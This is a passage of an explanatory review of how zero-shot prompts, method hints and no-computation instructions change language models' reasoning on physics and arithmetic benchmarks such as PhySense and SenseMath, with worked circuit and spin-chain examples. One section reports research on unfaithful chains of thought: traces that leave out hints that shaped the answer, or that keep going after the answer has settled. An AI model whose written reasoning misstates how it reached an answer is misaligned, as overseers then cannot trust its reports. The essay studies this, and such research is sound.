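# How zero-shot prompts, hints and no-computation instructions change the reasoning of language models on technical problems

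## Kinds of prompt, and how a change in reasoning is detected

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. People now give these models problems in physics, mathematics and programming, and researchers grade the replies to estimate how well the models reason. Adding a line of advice to the prompt, or banning long calculation, can change the answer, the method behind it, or both. A model may switch methods and reach the same answer, or keep its method and make fewer mistakes. Researchers study these effects by giving the same model the same problems with different wordings and comparing the results, but how much they can conclude depends on what they measured.

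*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a way of reasoning that uses the structure of the numbers to simplify or skip the standard calculation. Its example is 98 × 14. The standard method is to multiply 98 by 10 and by 4, then add 980 and 392 to get 1,372. Someone at ease with numbers is more likely to notice that 98 is 2 short of 100 and subtract 28 from 1,400, which gives the same answer. There is no such shortcut for 73 × 14. Brute force means working through everything when a shorter argument exists.

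The shortcut saves a few seconds with two-digit numbers, but in physics it can save much more time. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a square grid of 25 nodes with equal resistors between neighbours. One corner is at 0 volts, the opposite corner at V and a third corner at V/2, and the solver has to pick the true statements from five about the voltages elsewhere. The brute-force method is to set current in equal to current out at every free node and solve for 22 unknown voltages. The shortcut is to reflect the grid across the diagonal through the third corner, which swaps the 0 and V corners. Replacing every voltage u by V − u then restores the original circuit. A node on that diagonal doesn't move, so its voltage must satisfy u = V − u, which makes it V/2.

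That settles three of the five statements. The other two put a pair of off-diagonal nodes at V/4 and 3V/4. The reflection shows only that these two voltages add up to V, so the statements are either both true or both false. They are both false, because the actual voltages are about 0.33V and 0.67V, but showing this takes a little more work.

### The prompts

The table puts 98 × 14 in five ways. The wordings are invented, but each stands for a type that experimenters use.

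| Type of prompt | Example wording | What it adds to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | What is 98 × 14? Put the final answer in a box. | An answer format |
| Method hint | The same, plus: Notice how close 98 is to 100. | A pointer to a method |
| No-computation instruction | The same, plus: Avoid long calculation and argue from the structure of the numbers. | A limit on the method |
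| Direct-answer instruction | The same, plus: Reply with the number only. | A limit on what the model writes |
| Answer hint | The same, plus: A colleague thinks it is 1,392. | A suggested answer, right or wrong |

A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples and no hint. It is the usual baseline, though not quite a neutral one. Xu and colleagues already ask for a "concise and step-by-step solution" in their zero-shot prompt, so any effect of their other prompts is relative to a baseline that includes an instruction about style.

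Method hints vary a lot in strength. For the circuit, Xu and colleagues advise the model to consider the system's symmetries, without naming one. A stronger hint would name the diagonal, and a still stronger one would give the whole procedure. This difference matters when a hint fails to help, because a weak hint may have added nothing if the model was already looking for a symmetry and picked the wrong one. Answer hints differ from method hints because a model can raise or lower its score simply by copying the answer.

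The no-computation instruction rules out heavy calculation and tells the model to argue from principles. Xu and colleagues introduced theirs because some models seemed to calculate by default, which could hide an ability to use the principle. Some prompts fit more than one type. The "number sense" prompt of Zhuang and colleagues permits only easy calculations and encourages intuition and estimation, so it is partly a limit and partly a mild hint. They also wrote an opposite prompt, which forbids estimation and shortcuts and requires every calculation to be done digit by digit.

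A no-computation instruction restricts the method a model uses, whereas a direct-answer instruction restricts what it writes. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to reduce work. A model can follow a no-computation instruction and still write three pages of argument about reflections. Under a direct-answer instruction it writes only "1372", and it may have reached that number by any method, including some internal counterpart of long multiplication. The direct-answer instruction also removes the written working, which the model needs to get many problems right.

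### What a model writes before it answers

A language model produces text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. For each new token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one such pass allows only a fixed number of computations in sequence, whereas the number of steps needed varies from problem to problem. Writing the steps down gets around this limit. Once "2 × 14 = 28" is part of the text, the model can use it in the next step, and it can keep adding steps for as long as the problem requires. The text a model writes on the way to its answer, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, therefore serves as working memory as well as explanation.

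*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) distinguishes reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, from earlier models. Users of earlier models got a reasoning trace by adding a request such as "think step by step". Developers train reasoning models to write a trace before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. So a reasoning model will usually write long working even under a plain prompt, and an instruction to avoid calculation has to overcome that training.

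A reasoning trace may be an incomplete record of how the model got its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one that passes through the trace and one that bypasses it. For example, a model might recall that 98 × 14 is 1,372 because that product was common in its training data, and still write out a subtraction from 1,400. A reader would see a shortcut, although the model's answer did not depend on it. The trace can also mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when a model's internal state comes to favour its answer with when that answer appears in the trace. In the open models it covers, the two times often differ, and most often the trace continues after the answer has settled. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*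 (2026) describes the trace as a translation of internal computation into words that may omit or distort what influenced the answer. A hint in the prompt can be among the omissions.

Traces can still be informative. Nwadike and colleagues point to work arguing that a hint can affect the answer through the trace even if the trace never mentions it, so the omission does not prove that the trace had no effect on the answer. They also distinguish faithfulness from validity. A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct. If a model should subtract 28 from 1,400 but subtracts 14 and gets 1,386, its trace may be faithful but is not valid. If it recalls the answer and then writes out a correct subtraction it did not rely on, the trace is valid but unfaithful.

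### Four measures

Accuracy is the share of replies with the correct final answer. A program can measure it by comparing the boxed answer with the key, and it is the right measure of whether a prompt improved the answers. However, it depends on the marking rule. Xu and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 5% of the true value, so a model that rounded 98 up to 100 and answered 1,400 for 98 × 14 would be marked correct, being only 2% out. Zhuang and colleagues set 98 × 34 as a multiple-choice question with options ten apart, where the same rounding would not be enough to choose between them. A prompt that encourages estimation could therefore appear helpful under one rule and harmful under the other.

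Accuracy alone is not enough to identify the method a model used. As Nwadike and colleagues argue, a correct answer may come from recall, from learned association or from a real search through intermediate steps. When the answer is wrong, the model may have chosen a bad method or made a mistake while carrying out a good one.

Xu and colleagues treat the number of tokens a model writes as a sign of how far it reasons from principles. This makes sense for the circuit, where one method takes a paragraph and the other requires solving a system of equations in 22 unknowns. For 98 × 14, the two methods are about equally long, so the count can't distinguish them. The count can also mislead when the lengths differ. A model may find the circuit's symmetry at once and then check it by solving all the equations, producing a long reply that contains the shortcut. Or it may respond to the word "concise"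 by writing the same calculation more tersely. A drop in tokens is therefore evidence that the model used less computation, but only weak evidence that it used a new method.

Detecting a change of method requires reading the replies. A judge (a person or, more often, another language model) labels each reply with a solution path, meaning the method it uses to reach the answer. The results depend heavily on how the experimenters divide methods into paths. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a path by its decisive move and lists the paths separately for each problem. One problem asks how many towers of 8 cubes a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes. One path matches each tower of 8 to the single arrangement of all 9 cubes that begins with it, so the count is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. The other splits the towers by the colour of the unused cube and adds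 280, 420 and 560. One model instead started with all possible colourings and subtracted those that broke the rules, and its reply was labelled with the second path, as a variant of casework. A finer scheme would have given that method its own path, which would have increased the measured amount of switching.

Judges are fairly consistent but far from perfect. In Yang and colleagues' work, two AI coders chose the same path for 85.4% of 924 outputs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.805. Human coders then checked a sample of the outputs on which the AI coders agreed, presumably the easier ones, and matched the AI label in 84.7% of cases. Errors of this size make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If a judge mislabels 15% of the replies that use a shortcut and 15% of those that don't, a true rise in shortcut use from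 30% to 80% will appear as a rise from 36% to 71%.

A judge's instructions can also conflict with the definition it is meant to apply. Zhuang and colleagues count (100 − 2) × 14 as a shortcut, yet their prompt tells the judge that answers that "calculate exact values" are not shortcuts, and that subtraction is exact. On 100 replies also labelled by a human annotator, the judge's rates of shortcut use closely tracked the human ones across models and prompts (a correlation of 0.85) but tended to be lower, with an average gap of 18.7 percentage points. A judge that is equally strict under every prompt does limited harm to a comparison, but one that reacts to vocabulary could bias it, because a hint about symmetry will make the word "symmetry" more common in the replies whether or not the argument uses it. Even a perfect judge can label only the method written in the reply.

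Of the four measures, only intervention on the trace tests whether the written steps affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) lists the established versions: cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. Suppose an experimenter changes "2 × 14 = 28" to "2 × 14 = 38" and lets the model continue. If the model now answers 1,362, its answer depended on that line. If it still answers 1,372, the line may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction. The test alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

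Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid artificial edits. They stop a trace at some point, let the model finish it 50 times and record how often it reaches its original answer. Then they repeat this with one more step of the trace in place. The difference is the advantage of the step:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from the trace so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after the further step a. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model questioned the coordinates of a single point raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. A similar-sounding remark earlier in the trace had changed nothing. Language models given only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the data, which is another reason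 to be cautious about labels. The method takes a lot of computing time, since a trace can run to hundreds of steps, and the experimenter must be able to restart the model partway through its own trace. It measures how much the answer depends on a step but doesn't identify the solution path, so an experimenter who wants to know whether a hint changed the path still needs labels.

### Accuracy as a sum over solution paths

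Accuracy and labels fit together in a simple identity. If every reply belongs to exactly one solution path, then:

accuracy under a prompt = sum over solution paths of (share of replies using the path) × (accuracy on that path)

This is a way of recording replies, and it works for any model. It needs a category for replies that show no method and a rule for replies that mix two methods.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model uses a shortcut in 30% of its replies under a zero-shot prompt and in 80% after a method hint. It is right 90% of the time with the shortcut and 85% of the time without it. Its accuracy is then 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 85% = 86.5% before the hint and 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 85% = 89% after it. Half of all replies have switched methods, but accuracy has risen by only 2.5 points. If each method's accuracy stays fixed, the change in overall accuracy is the change in how often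 the shortcut is used multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the methods, here 50 points × 0.05. When brute force already works well, that difference is small, and even a complete change of method will barely change the score. On a test of 200 problems, 2.5 points is five more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

The reverse problem also occurs. In the last row of the table below, a hint only makes the model more careful and doesn't change its method.

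| Invented case | Share using the shortcut | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 30% | 90% | 85% | 86.5% |
| Hint changes the method | 80% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Hint only reduces slips | 30% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 89% |

An experimenter who recorded only the totals could not tell the two hints apart.

Accuracy on each path may not stay fixed when the prompt changes, because a prompt that changes how often a model uses the shortcut also changes which problems it uses it on. Suppose the shortcut succeeds on 95% of easy problems and 75% of hard ones, and the test has 100 problems. Under the plain prompt, the model uses the shortcut on 30 problems, all easy, and its accuracy on that path is 95%. After the hint, it uses the shortcut on 50 easy problems and 30 hard ones, and accuracy on that path drops to 87.5%. The drop comes from the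 added hard problems, since the shortcut is still as accurate as before on any given problem.

Psychologists who study children's arithmetic met this difficulty long before language models existed. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) separate the choice of a strategy from its execution, and note that a problem's features influence the choice. They also warn that people describing their own methods may over-report salient ones and under-report fast, automatic ones. This is close to the worry about traces. One remedy is the choice/no-choice method, which Siegler and Lemaire introduced in 1997 to get unbiased estimates of how well each strategy performs, as *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* recounts. Participants solve problems once with a free choice among a few strategies,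 and again with a single prescribed strategy for every problem. The prescribed rounds show how well each strategy works on the full set, whatever people would have chosen. An experimenter can do the same with a language model, provided the model actually uses the prescribed method.

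## Physics problems solvable by symmetry: three prompts compared

*PhySense* compares a zero-shot prompt, a method hint and a no-computation instruction on physics problems. Xu and colleagues wrote 380 problems, in 19 groups of 20, and gave them all to seven models under each prompt. They scored the final answers and counted tokens but did not label solution paths, so their results are good evidence about the prompts' effect on answers but only indirect evidence about any effect on methods.

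The problems in twelve of the groups rely on symmetry in electric and magnetic fields, resistor circuits, molecules or chains of quantum particles. The other groups require dimensional analysis (working out how quantities can combine from their units), a conservation law or an argument from topology. The problems range from undergraduate to research level, but none should need a long integral or a large numerical calculation. Xu and colleagues wrote them from scratch so that models could not recall the answers from training data.

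Four of the models were reasoning models: o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in "thinking" mode. The other three were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. All ran at their default settings. Every group score is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with one reply to each of 20 problems.

The hint depended on the principle behind the problem. For most symmetry problems, it began "Consider the inherent symmetries of the system" and added that using them could help. Other hints mentioned dimensional analysis, topology or the equations of motion. The no-computation instruction told the model to solve the problem "symbolically without performing numerical computations", to try to avoid complex calculations such as integrals and derivatives, and to focus on physics.

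### The resistor grid worked both ways

The 5 × 5 resistor grid from the previous section is one of these problems. Label the nodes by coordinates from 0 to 4, with (0,0) at 0 volts, (4,4) at V and (0,4) at V/2. Since the resistors are equal, every other node has the average voltage of its neighbours, so the 22 equations of the brute-force method look like this:

4V(2,2) = V(1,2) + V(3,2) + V(2,1) + V(2,3)

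The shortcut is to reflect in the line x + y = 4, which gives V/2 at (1,3), (2,2) and (4,0). Xu and colleagues conclude directly from this that the answer is (a), (b), (e), but a solver still has to rule out (c) and (d), which put (1,1) at V/4 and (3,3) at 3V/4.

A physicist might do that without calculating. All the current at the 0-volt corner passes through two resistors, while further in it spreads over many more, so the voltage changes fastest near the corner. Node (1,1) is halfway between the corner and the centre, so its voltage should be more than halfway from 0 to V/2, which rules out V/4.

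A solver who wants the exact value can let symmetry do most of the work. The terminal at (0,4) holds its node at V/2, the voltage the node would have had anyway, so the voltages are also symmetric about the other diagonal. That leaves five unknowns. In units of V, let p, q and r be the voltages at (0,1), (0,2) and (0,3), and let s and t be those at (1,1) and (1,2). Then:

- 3p = q + s
- 3q = p + r + t
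- 3r = q + 1
- 2s = p + t
- 4t = q + s + 1

The solution has s = 31/94, or about 0.3298, which agrees with the value Xu and colleagues found by solving all 22 equations. So there is an option between a one-line argument and brute force. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Xu and colleagues describe the problems as easy for experts using "a single guiding principle", which makes this one sound slightly simpler than it is.

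On the 20 square-grid problems, some models did better with the hint than with the zero-shot prompt, and others did worse. Gemini went from 7 solved to 10 and GPT-4.1 from 0 to 2, while Claude with thinking went from 9 to 6. DeepSeek V3 solved none under any prompt.

### Accuracy

The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all the problems, except that the Gemini row, marked with an asterisk, covers ten of the 19 groups. On those ten groups, o4-mini-high scored 31.5%, 30.5% and 30.5%, so Gemini scored higher under every prompt.

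| Model | Zero-shot | Hint | No computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 39.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| o4-mini-high | 35.3 | 35.8 | 32.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 28.4 | 29.5 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.1 | 22.9 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1 | 18.2 | 16.8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that neither added instruction significantly improved overall accuracy. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the instructions had no effect. The standard error of a score, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n the number of problems. For a score near 35% on 380 problems, it is about 2.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points if they are treated as independent samples, so a 5-point gain from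 a hint would probably not be statistically significant.

The one large change is GPT-4.1's rise from 61 correct answers to 87 with the hint, a gain of 6.8 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. This would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but seven models and two added instructions make 14 comparisons. Even if the instructions did nothing, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one gap this large. With the usual correction for 14 comparisons, the threshold is about 2.9 standard errors, which the rise doesn't reach.

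GPT-4.1's gain from the hint comes closer to significance when the two prompts are compared group by group, which is possible because both covered the same problems. GPT-4.1 scored higher with the hint in at least 12 of the 19 groups and lower in only three. The average gain is about 3.4 standard errors, almost exactly the corrected threshold for 19 groups. The hint probably did help GPT-4.1, but a second run would be worthwhile before anyone relies on the result. No other change in the table exceeds about 1.2 standard errors.

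All six models with complete totals scored slightly higher with the hint. Together they got 51 more answers right out of 2,280, a gain of 2.2 points, and Gemini's partial scores also rose. The pattern is weak, but a small general benefit seems more likely than none. The no-computation instruction had no consistent effect. Four of the same six models scored higher with it and two scored lower, and their combined total fell by six correct answers.

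A third of those 51 extra answers came from a single group, in which the problem writers had added small, irrelevant terms to a physical system. The solver is supposed to notice that the terms are irrelevant and use dimensional analysis. The hint for this group recommended dimensional analysis and limiting cases, which comes close to giving the method. DeepSeek R1 rose from 6 correct answers out of 20 to 11, and Claude with thinking from 6 to 13. On most of the symmetry problems, the hint gave only the kind of principle, and the model had to find the symmetry itself. A more specific hint would plausibly help more, but one group out of 19 could also show an unusually large gain by chance.

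GPT-4.1, by contrast, improved mostly on the three groups of circuit problems. It solved 7 of those 60 problems with the zero-shot prompt, 18 with the hint about symmetry and 16 with the no-computation instruction. Both additions may have steered it away from writing out circuit equations, but confirming that would require labeling its replies.

Single groups of problems are too small to support firm conclusions. One problem changes a group's score by 5 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of 11 points. On infinite resistor lattices, for example, DeepSeek R1's correct answers rose from 9 to 14 with the no-computation instruction, while o4-mini-high's fell from 6 to 3. Someone who saw only one of these results could explain it plausibly, but the two explanations would contradict each other.

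### Length of the replies

Only one model's replies became much shorter with the no-computation instruction, though all the models' replies should have if the instruction made them replace calculation with a short argument. In the next table, the GPT-4.1 row covers ten groups.

| Model | Zero-shot tokens | Hint | No computation | Change, zero-shot to no computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20,914 | 20,877 | 20,298 | −3% |
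| o4-mini-high | 7,988 | 6,991 | 6,406 | −20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 17,550 | 18,220 | 17,879 | +2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8,085 | 8,332 | 7,665 | −5% |
| GPT-4.1* | 754 | 826 | 902 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 749 | 797 | 769 | +3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 420 | 427 | 460 | +10% |

Xu and colleagues estimate that a human physicist's solution takes roughly 100 tokens. A reasoning model that wrote 20,000 tokens both with and without the instruction is very unlikely to have switched to such short solutions on most problems, though it may have started with a symmetry argument and then checked it at length.

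The models not trained to reason at length wrote more when told not to calculate. Their replies were already short, so leaving out calculation saved little, and the prompt also required physics analysis, which added words.

The 20% drop in the length of o4-mini-high's replies is large enough to suggest that it worked differently, but shorter replies weren't consistently more or less accurate. On circuits with other lattice shapes, its replies became a third shorter and it solved 15 problems instead of 12. On the problems with irrelevant added terms, its replies became 39% shorter and it solved 10 instead of 16. It may have skipped unnecessary calculation in the first group and necessary calculation in the second, but the group totals can't confirm this because they don't show which steps disappeared.

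### Conflicting instructions and strict marking

Conflicting instructions may have masked effects of the prompts. For problems with a numerical answer, Xu and colleagues tell the model to convert fractions, π and √2 to a decimal and "calculate the final numerical value", and they supply π to eleven decimal places. The no-computation prompt keeps these instructions but also asks the model to work without numerical computation.

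A similar textbook problem is to find the resistance between neighbouring nodes in an infinite triangular lattice of resistors r. If a current I enters at one node and flows out to infinity, symmetry sends I/6 through each of the six resistors at that node. If a current I leaves at the neighbouring node, another I/6 flows through the resistor between the two. Adding the two situations gives a current of I/3 in that resistor, so the resistance between the nodes is r/3. The argument needs no calculation, but the prompt still requires the answer as 0.333 while forbidding computation. Most models would presumably just do the division. But a model that treats the required decimal as permission to compute is no longer in the intended condition, and one that follows the ban literally risks failing an automatic check for a decimal. The fault affects only the numerical problems. Accepting r/3 or allowing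 one final conversion to a decimal would avoid it.

The other feature is that a multiple-choice answer is marked correct only if the model selects exactly the right set of letters. One such question describes a uniformly charged square plate with corners at (±1, ±1, 0) and asks at which of 26 listed points the x and y components of the electric field are equal. Reflection in the plane x = y leaves the plate unchanged and swaps the two components, so they must be equal at every point with x = y. Seven of the listed points satisfy this condition, and the model has to select all seven and no others.

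With the zero-shot prompt, Gemini wrote two double integrals and answered with two letters, one of them right. An exact-match rule gives that no credit, which seems reasonable, since marking each option separately would have given it 19 out of 26, the same as a blank reply. But exact matching can also give no credit to a model that judges almost every option correctly. If a model judged each option correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole question right in only 26% of attempts, or 6% if it judged each option correctly 90% of the time. These figures exaggerate the problem because real mistakes cluster, since one symmetry settles many options together. Still, a hint could improve a model's judgement on most options of a question and leave its score at zero.

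When a question has few possible answers, a model can get full marks even if it combines a good argument with a bad one. For example, a question with three statements and "none of the above" has only eight sensible answers.

### The spin chain

GPT-4.1 did just that on a problem about a row of 100 quantum spins. Each spin has components X, Y and Z, and angle brackets stand for an average over many measurements. The chain starts in the lowest-energy state of one energy function and then evolves for 100 units of time under another:

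- Start: H₀ = −ΣXⱼ − 0.9 ΣZⱼZⱼ₊₁
- Evolution: H₁ = ΣYⱼXⱼ₊₁Xⱼ₊₂Yⱼ₊₃

The model has to say which of these are true at the end:

- (a) ⟨Z₆₀⟩ = 0
- (b) ⟨Z₃₉Y₄₀⟩ = ⟨Y₉₀Z₉₁⟩
- (c) ⟨Z₃₉X₄₀⟩ = ⟨X₆₁Z₆₂⟩
- (d) none of them

According to Xu and colleagues, (a), (b) and (c) are all true. Statement (a) follows from a spin flip, which reverses the sign of every Y and Z. Both energy functions contain Y and Z only in pairs, so the flip changes neither them nor the state. ⟨Z₆₀⟩ must therefore equal its own negative, which means it is zero. The same flip proves (c) by showing that both sides are zero. Reversing the chain also proves (c), because it sends spins 39 and 40 to 62 and 61.

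GPT-4.1 chose only (a) with the zero-shot prompt. With the hint it chose all three and got full marks, but it justified (b) by claiming that the system looks the same when shifted along the chain. A chain with two ends lacks this symmetry, and even in an endless chain, a shift alone could not turn a Z followed by a Y into a Y followed by a Z. GPT-4.1 used the same absent symmetry to justify (c). With the no-computation instruction it chose only (a) again, this time arguing that a long evolution would bring the chain to thermal equilibrium. In fact, all the terms of H₁ commute, meaning the order in which they act makes no difference, and the chain returns to its starting state every π units of time.

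The hint changed both the answer and the method here, but the new method was unsound. A score based on accuracy alone would still count this as a success for the hint. The hint also did not improve GPT-4.1's total for the group, which was two of 20 problems under every prompt.

By contrast, o4-mini-high changed its method but not its answer. It chose (a) and (c) under all three prompts. With the zero-shot prompt and the hint, it proved (c) by reversing the chain. When told not to compute, it used the spin flip and noted that both sides are zero, which is also valid and a little quicker. These are single replies, and another run with the same prompt might produce a different one. The model used about 5,000 tokens per problem in this group, but the printed replies are short, so they omit most of its reasoning.

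Xu and colleagues count (b) against o4-mini-high because it overlooked time-reversal symmetry, and suggest that the concept may be rare in its training data. Their own argument for (b) has a gap, however. Reversing time turns the state at time t into the state at time −t. It therefore shows that ⟨Z₃₉Y₄₀⟩ changes sign when t does, which makes it zero at the start but not necessarily at t = 100. Because the terms of H₁ commute, it is possible to work the value out:

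⟨Z₃₉Y₄₀⟩ = ½ sin(4t) × (⟨Y₃₇X₃₈Y₃₉⟩ − ⟨Y₃₆X₃₇X₃₈X₃₉Y₄₀⟩)

The averages on the right refer to the starting state. At t = 100 the result has a magnitude of about 0.03. The other side of (b) has the same value, so the statement is true and the answer key is right, but time reversal doesn't prove it. When o4-mini-high wrote that no symmetry guaranteed (b), it was wrong about the statement, but there was some reason to doubt it. The example is therefore poor evidence that the model lacked a concept an expert would have used. It also shows that reasoning is harder to grade than answers, because the grader needs a correct argument to compare it with.

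### Do the models know the principles and misapply them?

Xu and colleagues suggest that their prompts had a small effect because the models may already know when to invoke a physical principle and make most of their mistakes in applying it. A hint that names the principle would then add nothing. They acknowledge that in some cases a model doesn't use the principle or can't work out how to apply it.

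Several other explanations fit the accuracy scores equally well. The hints may have been too vague. They may have led the models to use symmetry in many more replies, but with mistakes about as often as before. Or they may have had a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. Testing the original explanation would require measuring what share of zero-shot replies already use the right principle and how accurate those replies are. If the explanation is right, the share should be high and the accuracy low.

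The printed examples give the explanation mixed support. The spin-chain replies from o4-mini-high fit half of it, since the model looked for symmetries unprompted but correctly applied the ones it found. Gemini's reply about the charged plate doesn't fit at all, because it went straight to double integrals on a problem where symmetry was the obvious tool. GPT-4.1's overall gain, if it is real, also counts against the explanation for that model, since a model that already invokes the right principle shouldn't gain from being reminded of it.

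Another of Gemini's replies suggests a difficulty somewhere between knowing a principle and applying it. The problem places positive and negative charges on an infinite honeycomb lattice and asks at which of the listed points above it the vertical electric field is zero. Rotating the lattice by a half-turn about the vertical line through the midpoint between a neighbouring positive and negative charge swaps every charge with one of opposite sign. The rotation alone leaves the vertical field on that line unchanged, but reversing all the charges flips it, so the vertical field there must be zero. This holds for four of the listed points.

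Given the hint about symmetry, Gemini replied that it could see no obvious symmetry that would help, and gave eight letters as a guess. The reply shows that Gemini was considering the right kind of argument but had not found the particular symmetry, which is harder to see than a reflection because it combines a rotation with a change of sign. Xu and colleagues report that the models handled square lattices better than triangular or honeycomb ones, which fits this reading. A stronger hint that named the half-turn and the sign change could show whether Gemini's difficulty was in finding the symmetry or in using it.

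*PRL-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of harder problems from frontier physics research, sorts model errors by type and also finds that the main bottleneck, even for frontier systems, is choosing an unsuitable theoretical model or formula. Calculation errors make up roughly 20 to 30% of errors for most models. This is only indirect evidence about *PhySense*, since picking the wrong theory isn't quite the same as missing a symmetry, but it suggests that an instruction to calculate less would not address the larger source of error. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues more generally that accuracy reveals little about where a model's reasoning breaks down, and proposes a four-stage diagnosis instead.

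### Symbolic and numerical paths

In *Symbolic or Numerical?*, Dan, Cai and Wang (2025) labelled solution paths for a different set of physics problems. They gave DeepSeek models 193 college-level textbook problems and had a language model classify the reasoning. Two paths were the most common among the correct answers. One of the problems is to find how much thermal energy friction produces when a 14 kg crate slows from 0.60 to 0.20 m/s while someone pushes it 0.50 m with a force of 40 N.

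On the numerical path, the solver calculates each quantity as it comes up: 20 J of work, then a loss of 2.2 J of kinetic energy, then a total of 22 J. On the symbolic path, the solver first derives ΔE = Fd − ½m(v² − v₀²) and puts the numbers in at the end. This keeps the structure of the problem visible for longer, but the arithmetic is the same, so it isn't a shortcut like the one for the resistor grid.

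DeepSeek R1 favoured the symbolic path, more so in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. DeepSeek V3 mostly used the numerical path whether it was right or wrong. Dan and colleagues see symbolic reasoning as a driver of accuracy, but one of the models in their study casts doubt on this. A smaller Qwen-based model trained on R1's outputs used the numerical path in 73.6% of its correct solutions and 57.6% of its incorrect ones. With a zero-shot prompt it averaged 72.4%, against 62.8% for a larger Llama-based model that was also trained on R1's outputs but favoured the symbolic path. If models tend to use one path on easy problems and the other on hard ones, a path may also be linked to higher accuracy only because the problems are easier.

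One of their prompts asked the model to think step by step, and the other put three worked examples before the problem. The examples raised R1's average accuracy from 75.9% to 81.3% and lowered V3's from 59.5% to 37.1%. That drop is far larger than any change in *PhySense*, so added text can greatly affect accuracy, sometimes for the worse.

R1's reported scores with examples on classical dynamics (84.8%) and thermodynamics (66.1%) appear to have been swapped. The classical dynamics set has 56 problems, and no whole number of correct answers out of 56 gives 84.8%, but 56 correct out of the 66 thermodynamics problems does. Similarly, 66.1% is 37 out of 56. If the scores were swapped, the examples brought modest gains in both subjects, whereas the published table shows a jump from 62.5% to 84.8% in classical dynamics and a fall in thermodynamics.

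Dan and colleagues label the paths models used but don't report how often models used each one under each prompt. Xu and colleagues tested the prompts without labelling the paths. Researchers could combine the two designs to check directly whether the hint led GPT-4.1 to use symmetry more often. Experiments with arithmetic problems have since measured how often models use shortcuts under different instructions.

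### Models since 2025

No one seems to have published a rerun of *PhySense* on models from 2026, and its accuracy scores are almost certainly out of date. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six other physics benchmarks. After they corrected or removed faulty questions and fixed the marking, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on a set of advanced problems in condensed matter theory, the field the spin chain comes from.

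On the three benchmarks that drew on public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 audited failures to the question, the answer key or the grader, and the other four to the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for decimals and letters, but that conflicts with their no-computation instruction.

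A rerun would probably find much higher zero-shot scores, which would leave less room for any prompt to raise accuracy. It would still be unclear whether the newer models solve such problems by symmetry or by calculating quickly and well, because Ansari and colleagues' scoring accepts any derivation that leads to the right final answer.

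## Arithmetic with a shortcut: models told to use it or to avoid it

It is easier in arithmetic than in physics to decide in advance which problems will have a shortcut. Zhuang and colleagues did this in SenseMath, a set of 4,800 multiple-choice problems published in April 2026. They gave every problem to five models under three prompts, marked the 72,000 answers and labelled the methods. On four-digit problems with a good shortcut, a prompt recommending number sense changed the method in about half of the replies. Its effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent, and some models did worse with this prompt on problems without a shortcut.

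### Matched problems

The problems cover eight types of shortcut, including rewriting a factor that is close to a round number, cancelling terms that are nearly equal, comparing fractions by their distance from a landmark such as 1/2, and ruling out options by their last digit. Each type has 50 templates, which a program filled in with numbers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits. At each length, the program produced three variants: a strong one with a clean shortcut, a weak one where the shortcut leaves some calculation to do, and a control with no useful shortcut. That makes 400 problems for each combination of length and variant.

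One of the printed pairs uses two-digit numbers:

- Strong: What is 98 × 34? The options are 3,322, 3,342, 3,332 and 3,352.
- Control: What is 47 × 40? The options are 1,870, 1,890, 1,900 and 1,880.

The shortcut for 98 × 14 also works on the strong variant, where it gives 3,400 − 68 = 3,332. It doesn't help with the control, because 47 is not close to 100.

If a prompt raises accuracy on the strong problems, the gain could come from the shortcut or just from greater care. A general improvement such as greater care should help with the controls too, so the design allows a subtraction:

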